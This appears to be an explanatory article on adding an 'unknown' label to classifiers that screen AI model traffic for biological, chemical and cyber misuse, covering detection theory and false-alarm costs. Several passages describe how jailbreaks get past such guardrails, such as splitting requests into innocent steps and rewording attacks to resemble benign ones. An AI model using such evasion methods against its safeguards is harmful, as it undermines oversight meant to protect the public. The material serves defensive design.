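# Unknown-attack labels in classifiers for biological, chemical and cyber misuse

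## What misuse classifiers decide, and how a request can be new to them

A misuse classifier is a machine-learning model meant to detect when people use a larger AI system for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The larger system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answers requests in text and writes code. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get the model to help anyway. The classifier is a second check, separate from the model's own training. To build one, a developer collects or generates many requests and answers, labels each "benign" or "misuse", and trains the classifier to apply the same labels to new text.

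The method depends on new requests resembling the collected ones, and attackers have good reason to make theirs different. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually calibrate jailbreak defences on a fixed set of known attack methods. They add that new methods keep appearing after release, and that existing detectors do worse against them. One proposed remedy is a third label, "unknown", for requests that resemble neither ordinary use nor any misuse in the training data.

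### What the classifier reads

*SoK*, a survey of such screening layers by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines a guardrail as a function that takes in content and returns "allow" or "block". The content can be the user's request, the model's answer, or the model's internal signals as it works. If the guardrail returns "block", the system replaces the model's answer with a stock refusal. A jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model itself still writes something harmful.

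A classifier that reads only the request can stop an attack before the model starts to answer, but it has to predict what the answer will be. One that reads only the answer may be unable to interpret coded language without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that used one classifier of each kind, and found attacks that got past both. They then tried an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then uses it to check the answer in batches.

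The team paid people to attack both designs so that it could compare them. It counted an attack as a serious hole if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The attackers found 13 such holes in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, or roughly half as many per attempt. That ratio is uncertain because the attackers found only two holes in the exchange classifier. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though the team doubts that this difference affected the comparison much.

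The request that a classifier judges can include text the user never typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks on the company's Fable 5 models cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, and any of it can trigger a block. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in its taxonomy of biological safeguards that users may get past filters by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

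### From a score to a verdict

The classifier directly outputs a score, which the Forum describes as the probability that the content is harmful. Everything that scores above a threshold counts as misuse, and the developer has to choose that threshold because the data don't determine it. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and accepted whatever detection rate resulted. They later put a small classifier that needed little compute in front of a larger one. They chose the small one's threshold based on detection instead, setting it low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had on file, and accepted that about 10 per cent of all traffic would go on to the larger classifier.

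Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 requests reach a model in a day and that 20 of them are attacks.

| | Classifier: misuse | Classifier: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Legitimate requests | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the classifier lets through, here 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, 100 out of 9,980, or about 1 per cent. The base rate is the share of all requests that are attacks, 0.2 per cent. A developer can measure the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on test sets without knowing the base rate, but the share of flagged requests that are attacks depends largely on the base rate. In this table, only 15 of the 115 flagged requests are attacks, even though the classifier correctly passes about 99 per cent of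 legitimate requests.

Wang and colleagues measure the miss rate, which they call the "pass guardrail rate", and distinguish it from the attack success rate, which counts only the attacks that also get a harmful answer from the model. The model may still refuse an attack that the classifier misses, so the miss rate does not directly measure harm.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a "safety margin".

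### Why these three fields are hard

A single false-alarm rate hides large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's system, reports false alarms on 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither test contained attacks, but the GPQA questions used vocabulary closer to that of the harmful examples. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, and the paper concludes that the errors come mostly from the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry.

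That explanation is plausible for exam questions. It applies less well to cases where the legitimate task and the harmful one are the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples: makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with bad intentions can describe a project in the same terms, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do so.

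Cyber security faces this problem routinely. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" means that the same capability serves attackers and defenders. High-risk dual use includes much of what professional testers do when a client hires them to break into its own network. This work differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot reliably check either from text. Anthropic says it expects to block the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Even the prohibited category contains techniques that defenders use regularly. The label "misuse" therefore means that a request falls within a subject the company has chosen to restrict, and some people who make such requests mean no harm. Most of the argument about false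 alarms concerns near-boundary benign requests, which are legitimate requests on the same subject as dangerous ones.

### New in form, new in content

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which bear on the label a classifier has to assign, and background features, which are independent of that label. Formally, p(φ_b | *y*) = p(φ_b), where *y* is the label and φ_b the background features. A request can be unfamiliar because either kind of feature departs from the training data.

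Their example of a change in background is a classifier that has learned to tell praise from complaint in film reviews and is then given book reviews. Words such as "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise, but "book" replaces "movie". Their example of a change in meaning is a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. The customer writes in ordinary sentences, but the assistant has no category for the request. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes the same distinction in image recognition, using "covariate shift" for changes in the appearance of familiar categories and "semantic shift" for the arrival of a new category.

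For misuse classifiers, a request is new in form if it seeks a known harm in unfamiliar wording or format, and new in content if it seeks a harm absent from the training data, often in ordinary wording. The distinction does not carry over exactly, because an attacker may choose a strange format to hide a request, while film reviewers do not change their subject to hide their opinions. The form of a jailbreak is therefore some evidence about its label. A request can also be new in both form and content. Arora and colleagues allow for the same overlap in their own categories, which they assign by the more prominent change.

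Some research on unfamiliar attacks covers new methods of attack but not new harms. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) defines a novel jailbreak as one of a type that the classifier has not seen, and tests for it by leaving one type out of the training data. Qian and colleagues look for prompts that come from none of the known attack sources. A classifier could do well on either test and still have learned nothing about a harm that nobody thought to include in the training data.

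### What two labels do with a new request

A classifier with two labels has to assign one of them to every request. Its score shows which side of the decision boundary a request falls on, but does not separately measure how familiar the request is. A request may score 0.02 because the training data contained thousands of similar requests, all harmless, or because the data contained nothing similar and the request happened to share a few features with the harmless ones.

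The resulting error can be a missed attack or a false alarm. A politely worded attack with new content is likely to pass as benign because its style matches that of ordinary questions. A legitimate request in an odd format, such as a long file of encoded text from a programmer who wants help with a bug, may look like a known jailbreak and be classified as misuse. Novelty does not guarantee an error. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier on short film reviews that was right 93.8 per cent of the time on reviews of the same kind and 94.4 per cent of the time on reviews of local businesses. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 67.5 per cent on a new collection of sentences. A classifier's past accuracy is therefore little help in judging how reliable it will be on an unfamiliar request.

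Developers can already retrain a classifier to block a new attack, but only after somebody has found and reported it. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

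An unknown label is meant to catch an attack before that report arrives. It requires a measure of how far a request lies from the training data, in addition to the misuse score. Its value depends on how many more attacks it catches and how many legitimate requests it flags. In the invented table, 5 attacks and 9,880 legitimate requests passed as benign. If the label flagged 2 of those attacks and 99 of those legitimate requests, the miss rate would fall from 25 to 15 per cent, and the share of legitimate requests flagged as either misuse or unknown would double from about 1 to about 2 per cent.

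### The label and the action

Whether that trade-off is tolerable depends heavily on what happens to a flagged request, which is a separate decision. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier with openly available weights, is designed to leave that decision to the application built around it. The classifier returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the category of harm, a confidence score for that category and any further categories that apply. The application might then automatically block a request flagged with high confidence as cyber abuse, but send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or to human review.

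An unknown label could trigger a refusal, an escalation or just a log entry. A refusal leaves a legitimate user without an answer. Escalation sends the request to a stronger classifier, a human or a more restricted model, so the user waits longer or gets a weaker answer. Cunningham and colleagues could let their lightweight classifier flag a tenth of all traffic only because flagged requests got a second check. Refusing a tenth of all traffic would have made the product useless. On Fable 5, a flagged biology request usually goes to a less capable Claude model, but if the user has switched this option off, the conversation pauses instead. Logging doesn't stop an attack at the time, but it gives the developer unfamiliar requests to inspect and label for the next round of training.

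OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cyber security. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, places the answer in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the answering model's internal signals and can halt an answer partway while a separate check determines whether to resume it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cyber security.

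None of these systems, as their developers describe them, has a label for unfamiliar requests. OpenAI's first classifier sorts requests by subject, so it sends a strangely worded question about a pathogen to the safety reasoner for closer inspection if it can still identify the subject. If the wording also hides the subject, the question may never reach the safety reasoner.

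## How an unknown label is built, and when it can help

A classifier with an unknown label needs a rule for which requests receive it. Researchers have tried three kinds of rule. The classifier can learn an extra class from examples of "other" requests, decline to choose when its confidence is low, or measure how far a request lies from the training data. These rules often give different results for the same request, and a small body of theory describes what any of them can achieve.

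### Training an extra class

To build the extra class, the developer collects requests that fit neither "benign" nor "misuse", labels them "unknown" and trains the classifier on all three labels together. For each request, the classifier computes a number called a logit for each label and returns the label with the largest logit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) numbers the known labels 1 to K and puts everything unfamiliar into a single class, K + 1, because the system has to detect unfamiliar inputs but need not sort them.

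Collecting the examples is the hard part. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, a paper on image recognition, Bendale and Boult (2016) call such examples "known unknowns" and point out that nobody can train on every possible unknown object. A misuse classifier trained on encoded text, rare languages and odd role-play scripts would probably recognise more of the same. But that training would give it no particular basis for applying the unknown label to a politely worded request about a harm that none of the examples cover.

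In *Beyond the Known*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) make unknown examples from known data instead of collecting them. They train a language model on texts, each shown with a sample of the known labels, and the correct answer is "unknown" whenever the text's true label is missing from the sample. The model therefore practices answering "unknown", which it never does in ordinary training. However, the practice texts still come from known categories, so they may not prepare the model well for a harm outside all of them.

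### Rejecting requests with low confidence

A developer can also leave the training data alone and look at the logits. The usual measure of confidence is the softmax, which turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to one. The confidence is the largest of them:

confidence(x) = max_k [ exp(z_k / T) / Σ_c exp(z_c / T) ]

The temperature T is a positive number that the developer chooses, and plain softmax has T = 1. If the confidence falls below a threshold, the system returns "unknown".

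With only two labels, this rule just divides the misuse score into three bands. The two probabilities add up to one, so with a threshold of 0.8, every request with a misuse score between 0.2 and 0.8 becomes "unknown". If the system blocks those requests, it catches exactly the attacks it would have caught by lowering the misuse threshold to 0.2. The developer can treat the middle band differently from the top, but the "unknown" label adds no information beyond the misuse score.

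The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the difference between them:

E(x) = T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T)

In Fang and colleagues' version of the energy score, a high score indicates a familiar input. If one request has logits of 8 and 2 and another has logits of 2 and −4, softmax confidence is 0.998 for both because the gap between the logits is 6 each time. With T = 1, however, their energy scores are about 8 and 2. Low logits on every label may mean that the request has few of the features the network learned to use.

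Developers can train on outliers to make this energy score more reliable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained *AdaptiveGuard*, a screening model for chatbots, with a penalty for scoring ordinary prompts too low or jailbreaks from a separate outlier set too high. The classifier keeps its two labels, and the outliers change only the score. As with an extra class, success depends on how well the collected outliers represent later ones.

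### Measuring distance from the training data

The third construction compares a request with the training data directly. The developer runs every training request through a network and stores the internal representation, a long list of numbers f(x). For each label c, the developer computes the mean μ_c of these lists, and then a covariance matrix Σ that describes how widely the data spread around their means in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from a new request to a label is

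d_c(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

The formula scales distance by the spread of the data, so a difference in a direction where training requests vary a lot adds little to the distance. The novelty score is the smallest d_c(x) over all labels, and a request whose score exceeds a threshold counts as unknown. Yang and colleagues use this distance to detect unfamiliar prompts after deployment.

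A Mahalanobis score treats each label as one cloud around one centre. The k-nearest-neighbour score assumes no such shape. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, use it in a screening system at the security company Sangfor:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ_{x′ ∈ N_k(x)} [ 1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)) ]

Here φ(x) is the representation of the request, N_k(x) is the set of its k closest training requests, and the cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The score is the average distance to those neighbours, with k = 10 in their system. To set the threshold, they score each training request against all the others and take the 99th percentile of these scores, so about 1 per cent of training requests would count as novel.

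Both scores depend on the representation, so a request with new content may look familiar in one representation and novel in another. Bendale and Boult measure distance between patterns of logits because distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what an image shows. For text, Ming and colleagues describe new kinds of harm expressed in ordinary wording. These pass detectors that respond to odd surface features, but their meaning is far from that of the training data.

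### Four requests and four scores

An invented classifier shows how the scores can differ. It represents each request by two numbers, x and y. It was trained on four benign requests at (−3, 4), (−1, 4), (−3, −4) and (−1, −4), and four misuse requests at (1, 4), (3, 4), (1, −4) and (3, −4). It learned the logits z_misuse = x and z_benign = −x, so it classifies any request with x < 0 as benign.

The benign mean is (−2, 0) and the misuse mean is (2, 0). Within each label, x has variance 1, y has variance 16, and the two are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance to the benign mean is √[(x + 2)² + y²/16]. The neighbour score uses straight-line distance with k = 2. In this example, a request counts as unknown if its confidence is below 0.8, its energy is below 1, or either distance is above 3. None of these thresholds flags a training request.

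| Request | Confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Mean distance to 2 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (0, 4) | 0.50, unknown | 0.69, unknown | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| B at (−12, 4) | 1.00 | 12.00 | 10.05, unknown | 10.00, unknown |
| C at (−2, 0) | 0.98 | 2.02 | 0.00 | 4.12, unknown |
| D at (−2, 4) | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The classifier is most confident about request B, the request that least resembles anything in its training data. B's logits are −12 for misuse and 12 for benign, so the classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻²⁴), or almost exactly 1. B's Mahalanobis distance is √(10² + 4²/16) = √101. Its two nearest neighbours, (−3, 4) and (−1, 4), are 9 and 11 away, so their mean distance is 10.

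Request C sits on the benign mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but no training request lies within 4 units of it. This can happen when a label covers several separate subjects. If every benign example concerned either cooking or programming, the mean would not describe any real request. The neighbour score reflects this gap because it does not use the mean.

An extra class would depend on where the collected examples lay. Suppose the developer found "other" requests around (0, 20) and the network learned z_unknown = y − 10. A new request at (0, 20) scores 10 on the unknown label and 0 on the other two, so the classifier returns "unknown". Request B scores −6 on the unknown label and 12 on "benign", so the classifier returns "benign" and the request passes.

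### An ambiguous request is not a novel one

Request A lies halfway between the two groups and close to members of both. The classifier has plenty of evidence about such requests, but the evidence conflicts. A request is ambiguous when p(misuse | x) is near one half, and novel when p(x) is small under the training data. The two quantities can vary independently.

A professional security tester's request is a typical ambiguous case because it may read just like a criminal's. More examples like it will not show how to classify it, but proof of the user's identity might. For a novel request, a few labelled examples could be enough. A developer who gives ambiguous and novel requests the same "unknown" label may send the tester to a reviewer who cannot help, or ask for identification from someone who only asked about an unusual subject.

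Bendale and Boult likewise say that a confidence threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities on every label. This is because any increase in the largest logit raises the softmax confidence, even if the input is far from the training data. In the example, the logits keep growing as a request moves left, so the confidence approaches 1. Researchers have used this weakness to make "fooling" images, which are meaningless to people but which a network assigns to a category with near certainty.

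The energy score has the same weakness because it also grows with the largest logit, and request B has the highest energy of the four. But confidence does not rise with distance in every direction. A request at (0, 100) is very far from the training data and has a confidence of only 0.50. Whether a low-confidence rule catches a novel request therefore depends largely on the direction in which the request differs from the training data.

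Low confidence is still a useful signal alongside a distance score. A picture of an unfamiliar shark may produce a similar pattern of logits to a picture of a familiar one, only weaker. Bendale and Boult note that distance may then miss the new shark, so they also use a confidence threshold.

### Open space

The problem of request B has a formal name. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, use "open space" for the region far from any known data, where a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label. They observed that a common kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine, divides all of space into two halves and labels points at any distance from the training data. Their measure of the danger is the share of the labelled region that is open space:

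R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that gets the label, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the training examples with that label. In the invented example, all eight training requests lie within 5 units of the origin. With S as a disc of radius 50 around the origin, the classifier labels the left half of S benign, and 99 per cent of that half (1 − 5²/50²) lies more than 5 units from the origin. Scheirer and colleagues propose minimising R_O(f) + λ_r R_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and the constant λ_r sets the balance between the two terms.

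Bendale and Boult brought the idea to deep networks with OpenMax, which combines a distance score with an extra class. For each known category, they average the logit patterns of the training images that the network classified correctly, then fit a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average. For a new image, OpenMax uses these distributions to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier from each of its top-scoring categories, and it moves a matching part of each of those categories' logits to an "unknown" label. The system rejects the image if "unknown" comes out highest or if the winning probability is too low.

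"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" reports a test of OpenMax on 50,000 images from known categories, 15,000 from unseen categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax classified 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold did, a modest gain in accuracy of about 4.3 percentage points. The paper also proves that OpenMax limits open-space risk, which is how much empty space gets a known label, as measured on logit patterns. The proof does not limit the miss rate, because attackers do not spread their requests evenly over the space.

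### What the learnability theorems assume

Fang and colleagues asked when any method at all can learn to detect unknown inputs. In their setting, the learner trains only on known data. It then faces a mixture in which a share α comes from a second distribution it has never seen, and it does not know α either. A decision rule h has the risk

R^α(h) = (1 − α) R^in(h) + α R^out(h)

where R^in is its average error on known data and R^out its average error on unknown data. They call detection learnable for a family of known-unknown pairs if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the best that its set of rules allows as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

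Detection is generally not learnable if known and unknown data overlap. The theorem assumes that α, the weight of unknown data in the risk, may take any value, and that the set of rules contains one that is nearly perfect on the known data alone and one that is nearly perfect on the unknown data alone. Suppose a tenth of the known requests and a tenth of the unknown ones fall in the same region, with the same distribution. Flagging the region adds 0.1 × (1 − α) to the risk, and passing it adds 0.1 × α. Flagging is therefore better only if α exceeds one half, and the training data contain no information about α.

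Detection can fail even without overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable for the family of all pairs that do not overlap when three conditions hold: the set of rules has limited flexibility in a standard technical sense, for any input at least one rule calls it unknown, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept as known. For standard neural networks with softmax or energy thresholds, they found that detection in this family is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Requests of limited length in a fixed alphabet meet this condition, but there are so many possible requests that a guarantee of eventual success as the training data grow without limit has little practical value.

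Choosing a better threshold would not remove these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for AUC, which needs no threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen known input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting half.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the task easier by allowing any decision rule and letting the required amount of training data differ from case to case. Detection over all non-overlapping pairs was still impossible. They proved that no algorithm can keep its expected risk below α(1 − α) on every pair, where α is the share of inputs that are novel. If 1 per cent of inputs are novel, this bound is 0.99 per cent, compared with a 1 per cent error rate for a system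 that never flags anything.

Their positive result assumes that known and unknown data always lie more than a distance τ apart and that the developer knows τ. The system can then accept everything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and with enough training data it accepts nearly all known ones. The amount needed depends on the data, unless the developer also knows a limit on how widely the known data spread. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar results without a fixed gap, for non-overlapping data whose density changes smoothly enough. Those results also require limits that the developer knows in advance.

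The impossibility results cover the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have favourable properties. The results also exclude training on outliers, which they say often improves performance. The theorems therefore do not rule out a useful unknown label for misuse classifiers, but they show that its success must come from some property of the requests, such as a gap between attacks and ordinary requests. That gap is fragile here because the theorem treats it (τ) as fixed by the data, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a request until it lies closer to ordinary ones.

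### Attacks that look ordinary, and harmless requests that do not

Suppose request D in the table is an attack. Its Mahalanobis distance is 1.00, while that of every training request is 1.41. Its mean distance to its two nearest neighbours is also 1.00, while the training requests, each scored against the other seven, get 2 or 3. Any threshold low enough to flag D on either measure would also flag all eight training requests. Distance measures use only a request's position, so they miss attacks that lie among benign requests.

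Someone who describes a weapons project in the terms of vaccine research may produce a request that the classifier represents in the same way as a legitimate one. A more detailed representation helps if the two texts differ in a way that the old representation ignored, but no representation can separate requests with identical text.

Bendale and Boult argue that OpenMax is harder to evade than this suggests, because an attacker has to get a high score for one category while keeping the scores of the other 999 in a normal pattern. They concede that the method fails when the two categories are similar, such as two species of shark. A misuse classifier with two labels has only two logits, so it would gain much less from this defence. A distance score on its longer internal representation could restore some of the protection.

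Suppose request B comes from a programmer who wants help with a language released after the developer collected the training data. The distance scores flag it, and would be the same if B asked for help with a new kind of attack. Ming and colleagues allow for this by having a security team judge whether a group of flagged conversations is a new harm, noise or "benign drift", a harmless change in what users ask about. A legitimate request on a new subject will tend to trigger the label until the developer adds similar requests to the training data.

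The label can therefore help when new attacks lie apart from all the training data and few legitimate requests lie near them. Attacks that are new in form are more likely to meet this condition, because a disguise that hides a request from the classifier often also makes it look unlike ordinary traffic. Attacks that are new in content meet it only if the representation captures their meaning, and even then, requests from researchers who have just taken up the same subject may lie near them.

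## How many false alarms each extra caught attack costs

A developer can express the cost of an unknown label as the number of legitimate requests it flags for each extra attack it catches.

### The base-rate calculation

Let p be the base rate and m the miss rate without the label. Let r be the share of those missed attacks that the label catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that only the label flags. Out of N requests, pN are attacks. The classifier misses mpN of them, and the label catches rmpN of those. The other (1 − p)N requests are legitimate, and the label adds f(1 − p)N false alarms. Dividing the second result by the first removes N:

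false alarms per extra attack caught = f(1 − p) / (p · m · r)

With invented inputs of p = 1 in 10,000, m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, a million requests include 100 attacks. The classifier misses 40 of them, and the label catches 20 of those 40. If f is 1 per cent, the label also flags about 10,000 legitimate requests, or 500 for each extra attack caught. If f is 0.05 per cent, it flags about 500, or 25 for each extra attack caught. In the next table, m and r stay the same while p and f vary.

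| Share of legitimate requests that only the label flags | 1 attack in 1,000 requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |

A better novelty detector can reduce the number of false alarms per extra caught attack by raising r or lowering f, but r cannot exceed 1. Even a label that caught all 40 missed attacks would produce 250 false alarms for each one at f = 1 per cent. Most of the possible improvement would therefore come from lowering f. With Ming and colleagues' novelty threshold, f would be roughly 1 per cent if legitimate requests after release scored like the training data, and higher if users had moved on to new subjects.

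The number of false alarms per extra caught attack also rises as the classifier improves. If the miss rate m were 5 per cent instead of 40, the same label would catch 2.5 attacks per million requests, with about 4,000 false alarms for each. A developer who measures m only on familiar attacks will probably underestimate how many attacks the label could catch.

A small f can still affect many people. If each request were flagged independently, someone who sent 100 legitimate requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag at f = 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance at f = 0.05 per cent. In practice, flags would probably cluster on people who work in a rare language or a new field, while most users would never see one.

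### The precedent in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they built systems to search logs for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two strategies. Signature detection flags activity that matches known attacks, much as a misuse classifier does. Anomaly detection flags anything unusual, so it could catch new attacks, which is also the aim of an unknown label.

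Axelsson's title refers to the mistake of ignoring the base rate. In his example, a medical test is right 99 per cent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being sick.

Axelsson applied the same arithmetic to a small computer network with one security officer. He assumed that it logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 per cent of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58 per cent of its alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of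 such a system much more than the detection rate does.

Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature detectors came close to the requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before. Their false-alarm rates did not rise in the same test, and Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. He could not check because the data were unavailable. A test of an unknown label could have the same flaw. If the legitimate test requests come from the same collection as the training data, few of them will look novel, and the measured f will be too low.

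Axelsson assumed that his officer could tolerate at most 50 per cent of alarms being false, and thought even that was generous. Research on industrial plant operators suggested that most people would already have lost faith in the device at that level. With the invented inputs above, f would have to be 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 50,000, for half of the label's flags to be attacks. But Axelsson's limit is based on how many false alarms one busy person will tolerate. A misuse classifier can send its flags to an automatic check instead, so a developer may be able to accept a much higher share of false alarms.

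Later work on intrusion detection looked for ways to use alarms that are mostly false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies rules for waiting before responding, since acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that false alarms deserve as much analysis as real detections. For an unknown label, that analysis could lower f by supplying harmless requests to retrain on.

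### Comparing systems at the same false-alarm rate

The calculation so far compares a classifier that has the label with the same classifier without it. This favours the label, because the classifier with the label flags more legitimate requests, and a developer can make any classifier catch more attacks by letting it flag more legitimate requests. A developer can make the comparison fair by lowering the misuse threshold of the classifier without the label until it flags as many legitimate requests in total as the one with the label. The label is worth adding only if the classifier with it still catches more attacks.

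Suppose the plain classifier in the invented example flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests and the label flags another 1 per cent. The last two rows of the table give two results a developer might find after lowering the plain classifier's threshold.

| System | Legitimate requests flagged | Attacks caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, original threshold | 1% | 60 |
| Classifier with unknown label | 2% | 80 |
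| Plain classifier, lower threshold, first possible result | 2% | 70 |
| Plain classifier, lower threshold, second possible result | 2% | 85 |

In the first case, the label catches 10 more attacks than the lower threshold, with no more false alarms. In the second, the developer should drop the label and lower the threshold, even though the label halved the number of missed attacks.

The result depends largely on the misuse scores of the missed attacks. If they score just below the threshold, lowering it a little will catch them. If they score close to zero, as request B did in the example with two-number requests, the developer would have to flag almost everything to catch them, so a distance score has an advantage. A low-confidence rule on a two-label classifier is equivalent to a lower misuse threshold, so it can never do better than lowering the threshold directly.

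Axelsson describes a weaker test: any new detector should do better than choosing at random between settings that are already available. A developer who flagged 1 per cent of the passing requests at random would catch about 1 per cent of the missed attacks. In the example, that is fewer than one of the 40 missed attacks, so almost any working novelty detector would pass. Showing only that a label catches more attacks than chance therefore does not show that it is better than a lower threshold.

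The comparison needs test attacks of kinds held out of training, because the label is meant to catch those, and a lower threshold should already do well on attacks that resemble the training data. Even when the false alarm rates are equal, a lower threshold mostly affects people who send benign requests near the boundary, such as biologists and security testers, while the label affects anyone whose request is unusual.

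### When escalation is cheaper than passing or refusing

At 500 false alarms per attack, refusing every flagged request would be hard to justify, but a quick check might be worthwhile. The choice depends on three costs, in any common unit. Let c be the cost of a review that always reaches the right verdict, including the user's wait, M the cost of a missed attack and F the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Let q be the probability that this particular request is misuse. The expected costs are:

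- pass: qM
- refuse: (1 − q)F
- escalate: c

Escalating has a lower expected loss than passing if qM > c, or q > c/M, and a lower expected loss than refusing if (1 − q)F > c, or q < 1 − c/F. The developer should therefore escalate when q is between c/M and 1 − c/F. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same two thresholds and the condition for a gap between them, c < MF/(M + F). If c, the loss from a review, is larger than that, the developer should never escalate.

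Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a review carries a loss of 1, a wrongful refusal 10 and a missed attack 1,000. The developer should then send every request with a q between 0.1 and 90 per cent to review. Without review, the developer would refuse every request with a q above F/(M + F), or about 1 per cent. Review therefore catches some attacks that would have passed and spares many legitimate users a refusal.

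In the base-rate calculation with f at 1 per cent, 20 of the about 10,020 requests that only the label flags are attacks, so their average q is 0.2 per cent. That is too low to justify refusing them but high enough to justify reviewing them. Among requests that neither the classifier nor the label flags, about 1 in 50,000 is an attack. If missing an attack is more than about 50,000 times as bad as doing a review, the developer should review those requests too, and the label would no longer save any work.

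Real costs are much harder to state, partly because M depends on how likely the model is to refuse the attack anyway and how likely the attacker is to fail even with an answer. Hu notes that an application may suggest costs for errors, but that the costs of declining to decide are generally unknown.

### Chow's rule and unfamiliar requests

This rule extends an older result by C. K. Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. In the two-class version that Hellman and Raviv give in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970), the system rejects an input when the larger class probability is below a threshold t. How bad an error is compared with a rejection determines t.

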